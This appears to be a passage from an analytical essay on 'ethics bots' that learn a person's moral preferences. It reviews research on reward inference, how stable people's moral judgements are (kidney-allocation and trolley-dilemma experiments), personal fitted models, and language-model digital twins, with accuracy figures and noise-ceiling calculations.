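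As another remedy, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known, or that someone can label, and training a program to infer rewards from behaviour. The paper mentions earlier researchers who estimated people's skill in a driving task by relying on the fact that nobody wants to hit obstacles. A builder has no comparable fact about an owner's views on charity or meat, so the owner would have to provide the labels.

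So the bot will have to ask the owner why she bought the Prius, and her answer could rule out two of the three explanations. But she might say "I did it for the planet" even if she bought it to impress the neighbours, and she may believe it. Kim and colleagues mention research on "motivated blindness", an unconscious failure to notice unethical behaviour in oneself or others, and people can't report what they haven't noticed. The bot can best use her answer as a hypothesis to check against what she does when nobody is watching.

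The bot could also choose informative questions. The two lower rows of the table can separate the three motives, because concern for the environment gives yes to both, thrift gives no then yes, and status gives no to both. The bot could find out how much extra she will pay for cleaner petrol, somewhere between nothing and 32p a litre, by repeatedly offering the price in the middle of the remaining range. Five choices would narrow the answer to a penny. This works only if her answers stay the same and she has one motive or a steady mixture of them. If she knows that the bot is building a moral profile of her, these choices are also no longer private.

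### Prediction, and the step from shopping to driving

A builder could also try only to predict the owner's conduct, without explaining it. The arguments about planners and rewards don't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect prediction from the start, and all their rival pairs of planner and reward predict the same conduct. Rival explanations cause errors only where they disagree. Within one area of life, they usually agree about cases like those the person has already met, because they all have to fit the same records. A bot can order her next packet of recycled paper without any account of why she likes it, just as the thermostat repeats its owner's setting.

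Rawat and Rust describe a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The model only had to suggest routes, so it didn't matter whether people avoid hills out of laziness or to save fuel. It also learned from the pooled trips of many travellers, which a bot trained on one owner's conduct can't do.

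Predictions can hold even after some changes within an area. In another study that Rawat and Rust discuss, economists used Danish car owners' behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars to estimate what those owners want. They then calculated what would happen if the government cut that tax and raised the one on petrol. They went beyond their data, but only from cars at one price to cars at another. Their results come from simulations, so they don't show that Danes would really behave that way.

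The Etzionis' proposal requires more than this, because one profile is meant to guide all of a person's machines. Explanations that fit her grocery shopping equally well can imply different choices of petrol. To choose petrol for her, the bot has to know which features of her earlier choices mattered to her, and her shopping doesn't show that. If it mistakes a thrifty owner for an environmentalist, it can order her groceries correctly for years, and the mistake will show only when it buys cleaner, more expensive petrol. It would be right by luck to leave the air conditioning off, because that saves money as well as fuel. But if her employer paid for the fuel, the bot would be wrong about that too, because thrift would give her no reason to go without.

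The best reply is that the bot could learn from other people how choices in one area of life relate to choices in another. If most people who buy recycled paper and give to the Sierra Club also choose cleaner petrol, the bot can reasonably predict that its owner will too. This may work quite well, but finding out how well requires training a program on one area of life and testing it on another. Because the prediction is based on what similar people do, it will be least accurate for owners with unusual values, who have the most to gain from a bot of their own.

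A bot that only predicted its owner's conduct would also bring back the difficulty with Hal and Adam, because it would repeat the choices she is ashamed of. To avoid this, it would have to learn from her judgements as well as her purchases.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to look for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even a perfect record of someone's preferences would capture her values. A preference ranks two options without giving the reasons for the ranking. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and health. A program that learns the rankings without the reasons is unlikely to rank new options in ways the person would endorse. The Prius example raised the same problem, but here asking for more comparisons won't solve it.

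They add that some values resist comparison. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. A program that gives every option a single score would then assign her a ranking she does not have. Scoring each act separately can also miss how earlier events matter, such as a promise that makes today's choice wrong.

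The Etzionis have good answers to some of this. A bot's moral ranking can have gaps, and the bot can ask its owner when it reaches one. It can take promises into account if its description of each situation includes the relevant history. The definition of an ethics bot also allows it to store reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by several distinct values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. They warn that decisions alone may not contain enough information to learn such values, and suggest that language models, which learn from human writing how people use words like "helpful", could supply some of the missing information. A bot built this way would still report what its owner thinks she ought to do, but it would work that out from her reasons.

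That answer abandons the Etzionis' confidence that conduct reveals moral preferences, because a bot can't learn a person's reasons from purchase records. It also leaves open which tasks a bot could handle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a single score for each option suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Running a car's air conditioning is such a task because it mostly means weighing fuel against comfort, but deciding how much of someone's income should go to charity, and to which one, probably isn't.

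## Whether people have stable moral preferences to learn

The arguments about planners and rewards assume that the Prius owner wants something definite, and concern how an observer could find out what it is. Some psychologists doubt that people always do. They think a person often has no ranking in mind until somebody asks for one, and then puts it together from whatever considerations occur to her at the time. If moral preferences are like this, a bot that fails to find a person's preference may have failed because she didn't have one.

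*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training AI systems with people's judgements, summarises the evidence. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when they read about a 90 per cent survival rate than when they read about a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the facts are the same. Slovic argued in 1995 that people have no complete ranking in their heads and build preferences on the spot when asked. A bot trained on a person's choices could therefore report the opposite preference from one trained on her ratings, even if both learned accurately from their data.

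The bot may also help create the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences through interaction with a system, the system helps produce the signals it learns from. An owner who has never thought about cleaner petrol may form an opinion because her bot asked, and a differently worded question might have led her to a different one.

Answers that people construct when asked can still be stable. Someone who builds her answer from the same considerations each time will reach the same answer, and a bot can learn it as easily as if she had always had it. Researchers can find out how often this happens by asking people the same question again. Most of us expect moral opinions to stay the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) observe in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone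 who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, with no new reason, looks inconsistent.

### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues, whose kidney questions produced the 3,240 answers in the earlier table, ran two experiments to measure this kind of stability. They recruited 30 people for the first and 82 for the second, and gave them up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first experiment and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients from left to right and reordered their features so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. Many participants dropped out, and the results include only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

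Three of the repeated pairs in each experiment were easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 10, and A had a dependent, could work and was less overweight. Almost everyone chose A almost every time. The other three pairs were meant to divide people. In one, A would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. A got 53 per cent of the answers.

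Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the percentage of the time that a person gave her more frequent answer. It averaged about 99 per cent or more on the easy pairs. In the first experiment, it was 90 per cent on the only pair that divided people much. In the second, it was 86, 86 and 88 per cent on the three divisive pairs. The paper's abstract says that people changed their answers to controversial questions 10 to 18 per cent of the time, but its figures for individual pairs imply about 10 to 14 per cent.

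Individuals varied widely around these averages. On each divisive pair in the second experiment, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four were not much more consistent than if they had answered at random. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, used the weights to score the patients, and found that people switched answers more often when the two scores were close. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Leaving out the quickest answers made no significant difference to stability, and people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair that split 53 to 47. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five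 features.

That finding is a little circular, because the weights were estimated partly from the answers to the repeated pairs. A larger study by several of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by estimating the weights only from questions that did not repeat. It again found that people were less stable on pairs whose options were nearly equal by their own weights. The 404 participants departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were those who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks, so they may have been more conscientious than most.

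Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session of the second experiment. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. This seven-point gap, which looks bad for ethics bots, probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the two comparisons used different amounts of data. Each model of a single session was fitted to at most 60 answers, whereas the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Even an imaginary participant who followed one rule without exception produced models that agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

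### Dilemmas a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which somebody could cause one death so that five others would live. The participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Between 8 and 20 per cent switched sides of the scale, depending on the dilemma, with an average of 14 per cent. Forty-six per cent of the participants never switched sides on any of the six.

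Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements were about as unstable as answers to these dilemmas, so the dilemmas' artificiality may not be the reason for the changes.

Some participants might have changed their minds for a good reason during the week, which would be no cause for concern. A third sitting helps to check this. Someone who has changed her mind should keep her new answer, but someone who answers A with a fixed probability *p*, and B otherwise, has an even chance of switching back after a reversal. The chance that her first two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that they differ and she then switches back is *p*(1 − *p*), which is half of that whatever *p* is. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that the 241 people who completed a third sitting tended to waver. Those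 who had reversed their judgement of a dilemma once had about five times the odds of reversing it again. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that people may take such questions less seriously than real decisions, and may judge real cases more consistently. The kidney experiments have the same limitation, because nobody's transplant depended on the answers.

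### The noise ceiling

Instability limits how well any bot can predict its owner. Suppose that each time the owner sees a certain pair of patients, she chooses A with probability *p*, which is at least one half. A bot that always predicts A is right with probability *p*. Predicting B some or all of the time does no better, because B is right only with probability 1 − *p*. The noise ceiling for this pair, the highest accuracy that any model can reach, is therefore *p*. If she gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, no fixed prediction can be right more often than that.

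Her own earlier answer is a worse guide than that. If her answers on two days are independent, they match when both are her usual answer or both are the other one, and the probability of this is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

A bot that knew her usual answer would therefore predict what she says on Thursday better than her own answer on Monday does. (If 86 per cent is the average for a group whose members differ by as much as Boerstler's participants, the second figure rises to about 80 per cent, because steady people agree with themselves so often.)

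The 14 per cent figures from the two kinds of study measure different things. In the kidney experiments, people departed from their usual answer to a divisive pair roughly 14 per cent of the time. The figure for the dilemmas is how often a person's answers at two sittings contradicted each other. If all the participants were equally steady and none chose the middle of the scale, that rate of contradiction would mean they gave their usual answer about 92 per cent of the time, since 2 × 0.924 × 0.076 ≈ 0.14. So people were steadier about the dilemmas than about the hardest kidney choices.

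Measured stability also slightly overstates how consistent people are. If someone saw a pair 20 times and tossed a coin for each answer, she would give her more frequent answer about 59 per cent of the time on average. If she saw it only six times, as people who completed three sessions of the larger study did, the figure would be 66 per cent. The true ceilings are therefore somewhat lower than the measured ones, mainly for people who were close to undecided.

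The ceiling on a bot's accuracy over a set of choices is the average of the ceilings for each choice. If a tenth of an owner's decisions were as hard for her as the divisive pairs and the rest as easy as the others, a bot could in principle be right nearly 98 per cent of the time. It could do better if it could tell from the time of day or her tiredness which answer she was about to give, but it would then be predicting her mood as well as her moral preferences.

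### What people were doing when they wavered

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. The participants chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices aloud. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' experiment, in which many people had changed their answers about those patients.

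Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature more or less importance depending on its value. One considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, because they could not say that two children losing a parent was worse than one. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, having heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. To simplify a hard choice, participants discarded small differences and then went by the most important feature left, or gave each patient points and added them up. Such shortcuts can make a person's answers unstable even if their values are stable. For example, someone might dismiss a two-year difference in waiting time today but find it substantial tomorrow, and so may give the kidney to a different patient.

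Four participants changed their opinions as they talked. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, but later saw it as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change their decision. A person who guesses at missing facts may guess differently next week. Another participant chose the patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", unlike Sparrow's Adam, who slept easily after taking his app's advice.

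### Whether instability defeats the project

If an ethics bot's owner would save A on Monday and B on Thursday for no reason, a sceptic can argue that there is no fact about her moral preference for the bot to get right or wrong. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong lend this some support by suggesting that people whose judgements change arbitrarily seem to lack underlying moral values that guide them.

The kidney results fit a milder view better, because people changed their answers mostly when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, and hardly ever when one clearly ranked higher. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time without changing her strategy. A bot that reported her as undecided between them would be correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* similarly accepts that a person who chooses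 A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference for A, which can be worth learning.

But the 99 per cent figure is only mildly reassuring, because the easy pairs were easy for nearly everybody, and a bot could get them right without knowing anything about its owner. A personal bot is worth having only for questions on which people disagree, and average stability was lower on those. The best evidence that such a bot has something to learn is the 15 to 23 people who gave the same answer to a divisive pair every time. Their answers differed from other people's and didn't change, at least for two weeks.

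Instability also makes learning harder, because close calls reveal the most about how someone weighs one thing against another. The earlier search for the most an owner would pay for cleaner petrol relied on five such choices. If each choice were as unstable as a divisive kidney question, the chance that all five matched her usual answers would be 0.86⁵, or about 47 per cent.

How much this hinders learning depends on what varies. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with known preferences and compared programs that always picked the most informative question with one that picked questions at random. When the simulated people wavered only between options they valued almost equally, the better of the selective programs still learned faster than the random one. When the weights behind their answers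 varied, selective questioning kept its advantage only if the variation was small, and real people may vary in both ways.

### Today's answer, the usual answer or the considered one

If an owner's answers change, her bot needs a rule for which one to follow. She is there to insist on her latest answer, and it is the first that can reflect a real change of mind, but it can also reflect something temporary, such as a bad night's sleep.

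The usual answer filters out most of that, and a few questions will usually find it if she has one. If she gives it 86 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 98 per cent. If she gives it only 55 per cent of the time, the majority of three will match it only about 57 per cent of the time, but then it matters less to her which answer the bot picks. It may still matter a great deal to somebody else. Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients are not indifferent about who gets the kidney. The usual answer also takes time to change after she changes her mind, and it can consistently differ from what she believes, as it would for the employer with the biased hiring record.

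An owner's view of what ought to be done is arguably the answer she would give after thinking the question through with the facts in front of her, and she may not have that answer until she has done the thinking. The bot also cannot assume that she thought carefully about an answer because she took a long time over it, though the theory of resource rationality might suggest this. In the kidney experiment, slow answers to the divisive pairs departed more often from participants' usual choices. The participants could have been having second thoughts, or they could just have been stuck.

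Many of the steadier participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues say the participants may have been mentally tired, in which case a bot should favor their earlier answers, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should favor the later ones. Repeated choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too.

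For an air conditioner, the bot could reasonably follow its owner's usual answer unless she gives a different instruction that day. Before sending a large gift to charity, it would do better to point out that she chose differently last month, ask her why, and ask again on another day.

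## How well models fitted to one person's choices predict that person

Many people have a usual answer even to questions on which they sometimes waver. Researchers have tried to predict that answer, mainly with fitted models, which are statistical models trained on one person's recorded choices. They ask the person to pick one option from each of a series of pairs, fit the model to some of the answers, and count how many of the others it predicts.

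### One weight for each feature

The simplest fitted model describes each option by a few features and gives each feature a weight. It multiplies the features by their weights and adds the results to get a score for each option. The difference between the scores determines how likely the person is to choose A over B:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·(*x*A − *x*B))).

Here *x*A and *x*B are the feature lists for the two options, and *w* is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results.

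Suppose a woman's weights are 0.8 for each decade of life a patient would gain and 0.5 for each dependent. Patient A would gain two decades and has no dependents, so A scores 1.6. Patient B would gain one decade and has two dependents, so B scores 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. The difference is −0.2, and 1/(1 + exp(0.2)) is about 0.45, so she has a 45 per cent chance of choosing A. If A would gain three decades and had two dependents, while B would gain one decade and had none, the difference would be 2.6 and the chance about 93 per cent. The formula therefore describes someone who is inconsistent when the choice is close but consistent when it is easy, like most of the people who answered the repeated kidney questions.

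The ratio of the weights determines whom she usually prefers. Here a decade of life counts for as much as 1.6 dependents. Doubling both weights would keep that ratio the same but make her more consistent, so her chance of choosing A in the close case would fall from 45 to 40 per cent.

A program looks for the weights that make her recorded answers most probable. Suppose she chooses B in the close case. The weights above gave that answer a 55 per cent chance. If each dependent counted for only 0.3, B would score 1.4, and the chance of her choosing B would be 45 per cent. Her answer is only slight evidence for the higher weight, so the program needs more than a handful of answers.

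A fixed weight cannot represent the thresholds that Keswani and colleagues heard about in their interviews, such as caring whether a patient has children but not how many. Decision trees and neural networks are flexible enough to do so. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether A is over 60, and makes a separate prediction at the end of each branch. A neural network combines the features in several layers and can represent almost any pattern, including ones that appear in the data by chance.

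### Twenty choices to learn from

One of the clearest tests of fitted models uses answers collected for *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 132 people to choose between two imaginary kidney patients in each of 40 pairs. The patients' ages, alcohol consumption and numbers of young dependents were generated at random, and each participant saw a different sequence of pairs. A second group of 132 people answered the same sequences but could also choose to toss a coin.

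In an appendix to *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used 20 of each person's answers to predict the other 20. They fitted a small neural network and a decision tree to each person separately. They also gave the same 20 answers to eight language models and asked them to predict the rest as if they were that person. The table gives the percentage of answers each method predicted correctly.

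| Method | Participants had to choose | Participants could toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fitted to the person | 82.4 | 76.1 |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Language models shown the person's 20 answers | 51.0 to 64.2 | 42.8 to 54.5 |
| The same language models shown no answers | 53.5 to 64.2 | 40.6 to 51.6 |

When participants had to choose, the network correctly predicted 16 or 17 out of 20 answers for the average person. This is far better than chance, but chance is a weak baseline. McElfresh and colleagues found that participants' weights were broadly similar, with most preferring younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents. A program could therefore do fairly well by predicting what people in general would say.

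In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues trained one network on the first 30 answers of all 132 participants and tested it on their last ten. The network's input did not identify the participant, so it made the same prediction for a given pair whoever was answering. This pooled network was right 76.6 per cent of the time. The personal networks were about six percentage points more accurate, although each was trained on 20 answers and the pooled network on 3,960.

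With decision trees, the pooled model scored 77.6 per cent, slightly more than the personal ones. But among the people who had the option of tossing a coin, personal models did better than pooled ones, by seven points for the tree and almost ten for the network. These comparisons are rough because the pooled and personal models were tested on different sets of questions, but they suggest that most of the 82 per cent comes from opinions the participants shared, and that fitting the right kind of model to one person adds several points.

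The experiment did not measure how often people would have contradicted their own answers, so the noise ceiling is unknown and it is hard to say how much better a model could do. The score also depends on the mix of questions, since random pairs include some easy ones in which one patient is younger, drinks less and has more dependents. Twenty test questions are too few to grade a model of any one person, because a model with a true accuracy of 82 per cent would often score anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent by luck.

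### Confident mistakes

McElfresh and colleagues had already fitted a network of the same size to the same people and measured the probability it assigned to each person's actual answers. For the typical participant who had to choose, this averaged about 97 per cent on the answers used for training and 61 per cent on new ones. These are geometric averages, which a single confident mistake can lower sharply. The simple formula with one weight per feature averaged 59 per cent on the training answers and 58 per cent on new ones. It learned less from the training answers, but almost everything it learned carried over to the new ones.

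The network had 512 adjustable numbers between its two inner layers alone, but was fitted to only 20 answers. It could match those answers almost perfectly without capturing the reasons behind them, a problem statisticians call overfitting. In the coin-toss group, it gave people's new answers an average probability of 32 per cent, slightly worse than giving each of the three possible answers a third. Yet among the 132 people who had to choose, it was the best of the eight models at predicting 61 of them. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that it describes some people accurately and others badly.

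For an ethics bot, being confident in wrong predictions matters more than the overall score suggests. A bot that is right four times in five could still be useful if it asked its owner about the cases it would otherwise get wrong. But a network that is nearly as confident when it is wrong as when it is right can't reliably identify those cases, so it would rarely ask.

### What the language models missed

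Twenty answers clearly contain information about the person, since the small networks were able to use it, but the language models mostly were not. When participants had to choose, giving the language models these answers improved the predictions of four and worsened those of the other four, and average accuracy stayed between 58 and 59 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 58.5 to 64.2 per cent. Predicting what people in general prefer would have been more accurate than any of the eight models, but that requires knowing the general preference.

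The eight models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and two versions of DeepSeek, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The teaching method may also have limited their accuracy, because examples in a prompt don't change a language model's weights. When Dickerson and colleagues adjusted the weights of another model, Qwen 3 14B, by training it on the pooled answers, its accuracy rose from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent, level with the pooled network. So a language model could learn what these participants tended to choose, though this training taught it nothing about any one of them. Twenty bare choices also provide much less information than the interviews used to build many digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as a particular person would.

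### When people could toss a coin

In a pilot study by McElfresh and colleagues, 60 people had to choose in each of 15 pairs, and another 62 could toss a coin instead. The personal network's score was lower in the coin-toss group, but it had three possible answers to predict there instead of two. The more important difference is that participants in that group chose the coin toss 30 per cent of the time.

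The patient whom most people preferred got 83 per cent of the answers when people had to choose and 62 per cent when they could toss a coin instead. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who would have tossed a coin chose the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when they had to choose. If people tossed a coin only when they were indifferent, that share should have been about half.

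McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose between them overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. When people could toss a coin instead, most did. A bot trained on the forced choices would predict further forced choices very well, and it would give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time. Its owner may think that one drink a week is no reason to let someone die, and that the fair thing is to leave it to chance. The bot would then be wrong about what she thinks ought to be done, and measuring its accuracy on forced choices would not reveal the error.

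Adding a coin to the list of answers does not fully solve this, because people toss it for different reasons. McElfresh and colleagues compared several models for each of the 106 people who had used it at least once. A model in which people toss the coin when the two patients score about the same gave the best predictions for 29 of them. A model in which they toss it when both patients have a strong claim was best for 22, and the neural network, which offers no explanation, was best for 30. A bot's designers therefore can't assume that an owner who declines to choose considers the options equally good.

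Language models trained on the pooled answers of the coin-toss group learned to toss coins, but mostly on the wrong questions. More than 60 per cent of their tosses came on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to toss on more than three quarters of the questions where the person had tossed.

### Eight choices and other people's answers

An owner may not have the patience to answer even 20 questions. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used only eight answers per person from the Moral Machine, the online experiment about driverless cars. (The first author, Richard Kim, is not the Kim who wrote with Hooker and Donaldson.) Each visitor to the site saw 13 scenarios in which a car with failed brakes must stay on course or swerve, and each choice would kill different people or animals.

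They used the same formula as in the kidney example, with 18 features such as being old, female or a doctor. Someone who saves a female doctor instead of a man may be giving weight to her sex, her profession or both. Eight answers are too few to determine 18 weights, because many different sets of weights would fit them equally well.

Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average. The model starts from that average and adjusts the weights to fit the person's own answers. It also learns which weights go together. If people who give a high weight to infants usually give one to pregnant women as well, a person's answer about an infant changes the model's prediction of how they will answer about a pregnant woman.

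Kim and colleagues tested their hierarchical model on groups of 4 to 128 people drawn from a set of 10,000. They fitted it to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with models that used one set of weights for everybody and with a model fitted to each person separately. The separate model did no better in large groups than in small ones, because it used no information from other people. The hierarchical model improved steadily as the group grew. Kim and colleagues say it outperformed the shared-weights models because it accounted for individuals, and the separate model because it also learned from the group.

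The fitted weights also predicted response times, which were not used to fit them. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, participants took longer over scenarios in which their estimated weights made the two outcomes nearly equal.

This is the remedy suggested earlier for the Prius owner, applied within one kind of dilemma, and it has the same drawback. If someone gives no extra weight to children, unlike nearly everyone else, the model will predict her choices as if she were typical until her own answers outweigh the group's.

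### Choosing the next question

Another way to get by with fewer questions is to choose each one based on the earlier answers, as in the search for the most an owner would pay for cleaner petrol. Researchers call this active learning.

In the simulations described earlier, Keswani and colleagues tried two such methods. One selected the pair for which the current model's prediction of the person's choice was least certain. The other kept track of many possible models and selected the question whose answer would narrow them down the most. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers then tested the fitted model on 1,000 new pairs.

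Both methods beat random questions as long as the person's weights stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues then had the simulated people change their minds partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the one they cared about most. With five features, the second method usually recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 more questions. With ten features and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because their earlier questions had been chosen to refine weights the person no longer had.

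Selective questions also lost much of their advantage when the program used the wrong kind of model. When the simulated people followed decision trees but the program assumed they weighed features, selective questions did at best slightly better than random ones, and sometimes did worse when there were few features. Leaving out features that the person cared about lowered accuracy and narrowed the gap between the methods. A builder who doesn't yet know how an owner makes decisions might therefore start with random questions and switch to selective ones once a model has accurately predicted answers it wasn't fitted to.

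### Letting people check their own models

A person can also inspect a model of herself and say whether it is right. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Procaccia and colleagues, describes a system in which people did this for a service that transports donated food. The most efficient choice of which organisation receives a donation may not be the most equitable one. Participants built computational models of their own views on this trade-off, and the system used these models to vote on their behalf.

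The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. This confidence matters because an owner who can't recognise herself in her bot has good reason to switch it off. But it is weak evidence that the models were accurate, since people can be wrong about themselves, as the Nest owners were about their own schedules.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a more demanding check, an experiment on preference models that people can read and correct in ordinary language. Participants compared summaries of what two models had inferred about them, each listing the five dimensions with the most positive weights and the five with the most negative. They also judged the models' predictions about new pairs, which the researchers selected so that the models would disagree wherever possible. This is sensible, because a pair on which both models agree can't show which is better.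 But a participant who sees a prediction before she judges it may talk herself into agreeing, which weakens the experiment as a test of accuracy.

A language model supplied the dimensions in this experiment. If that works for moral choices, it would ease one limitation of the kidney studies, in which researchers decided in advance that only age, drinking and dependents would count. Participants who cared whether a patient had been waiting for years could not base their choices on that.

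### How far these are ethics bots

The personal kidney models meet the first of the Etzionis' two requirements because they assess a person's preferences, though only on one narrow question. They are a more convincing example than the Nest thermostat because who should receive a kidney is plainly a moral question. The person answering gains nothing either way, so the model does not have to separate her principles from her comfort or her budget.

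That separation was the hardest part of learning from the Prius owner's shopping, and the experiments avoid it by asking people directly what should happen. Their results are evidence that a program can learn moral preferences from a person's answers to well-designed questions, but they don't show that it can learn them from her receipts, which is what the Etzionis mainly proposed. The choices were also hypothetical, and each model was tested on the kind of dilemma it had learned from. Kim and colleagues suggested trying weights from one kind of dilemma on another, but did not try it.

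None of the kidney or Moral Machine models met the second requirement, controlling a machine. The models in *WeBuildAI* came closer, since their votes were meant to decide where donations went. But any one of those models could be outvoted, while an ethics bot is supposed to carry out one owner's wishes.

Connecting a fitted model to a machine would not be difficult. A car could ask its owner 20 questions about when to stop for hitchhikers and how much room to give cyclists beyond the legal minimum, fit a model to her answers, and drive accordingly. This would be an ethics bot, though a very limited one. If the results for kidney allocation carry over to driving, it would match her opinions a few percentage points more often than a factory setting based on what most drivers think.

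## How well language models answer for a particular person

A model fitted to someone's choices between kidney patients can't be used to decide whether her car should stop for a hitchhiker. A digital twin can produce an answer, though it may be wrong, because it is a language model and accepts any question put into words. That brings it closer to what the Etzionis wanted, a single profile to guide all of a person's machines.

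The simplest way to make a twin is to put information about a person, such as an interview transcript or survey answers, into the model's prompt. The builder then adds a new question and tells the model to answer as that person would. If she mentioned the answer, the model can find it in the text. Otherwise it has to infer one from what she said and from what it learned in training about people in general. A builder can also fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights through further training, either on the person's own records or on many people's profiles paired with their answers.

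Most of the language models given only 20 kidney choices learned little from them. The main tests of digital twins give the model far more information.

### A thousand people and a two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours, asking about their life story and their views on society and following up on their answers. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

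The original version of the study used GPT-4o and reported that twins built from the interviews reproduced people's survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is scaled, meaning that the twin's accuracy is divided by the participants' own accuracy when they repeated the survey two weeks later. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and her twin matches 68 of the original 100, the twin's scaled accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

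Scaling avoids penalising twins of people who answer inconsistently, but it makes weak predictions look strong. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers. A program that gave everybody the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a scaled accuracy of about 75 per cent, even though the program would have known nothing about any individual.

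As with the kidney questions, the noise ceiling is higher than the rate at which people repeat their answers, which here is 0.795. If each person gives each possible answer with a fixed probability, the ceiling is at most the square root of that rate, or about 0.89. The ceiling for these questions is therefore between 80 and 89 per cent.

Park and colleagues have since corrected several errors in their analysis and rerun it with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. They now report accuracy without scaling. The twins were not given a participant's answer to the question they were predicting, and the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated questions in the interview. The table gives the percentage of the twins' answers that matched the participants' answers, for all 150 remaining questions and for the 30 on social and moral attitudes.

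| What the model was given | All questions | Social and moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4 | 61 |
| The interview | 69.4 | 65 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3 | 68 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8 | 69 |
| *Participants' own answers two weeks later* | *79.5* | *79* |

Newer models do better, as the Etzionis expected. The researchers gave a series of OpenAI models the same instructions and the same interviews with 50 of the participants. Accuracy rose by five percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol, to 70 per cent, while the participants themselves scored 80 per cent. Training on other participants' profiles and answers also helped. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, the highest of any model in the study.

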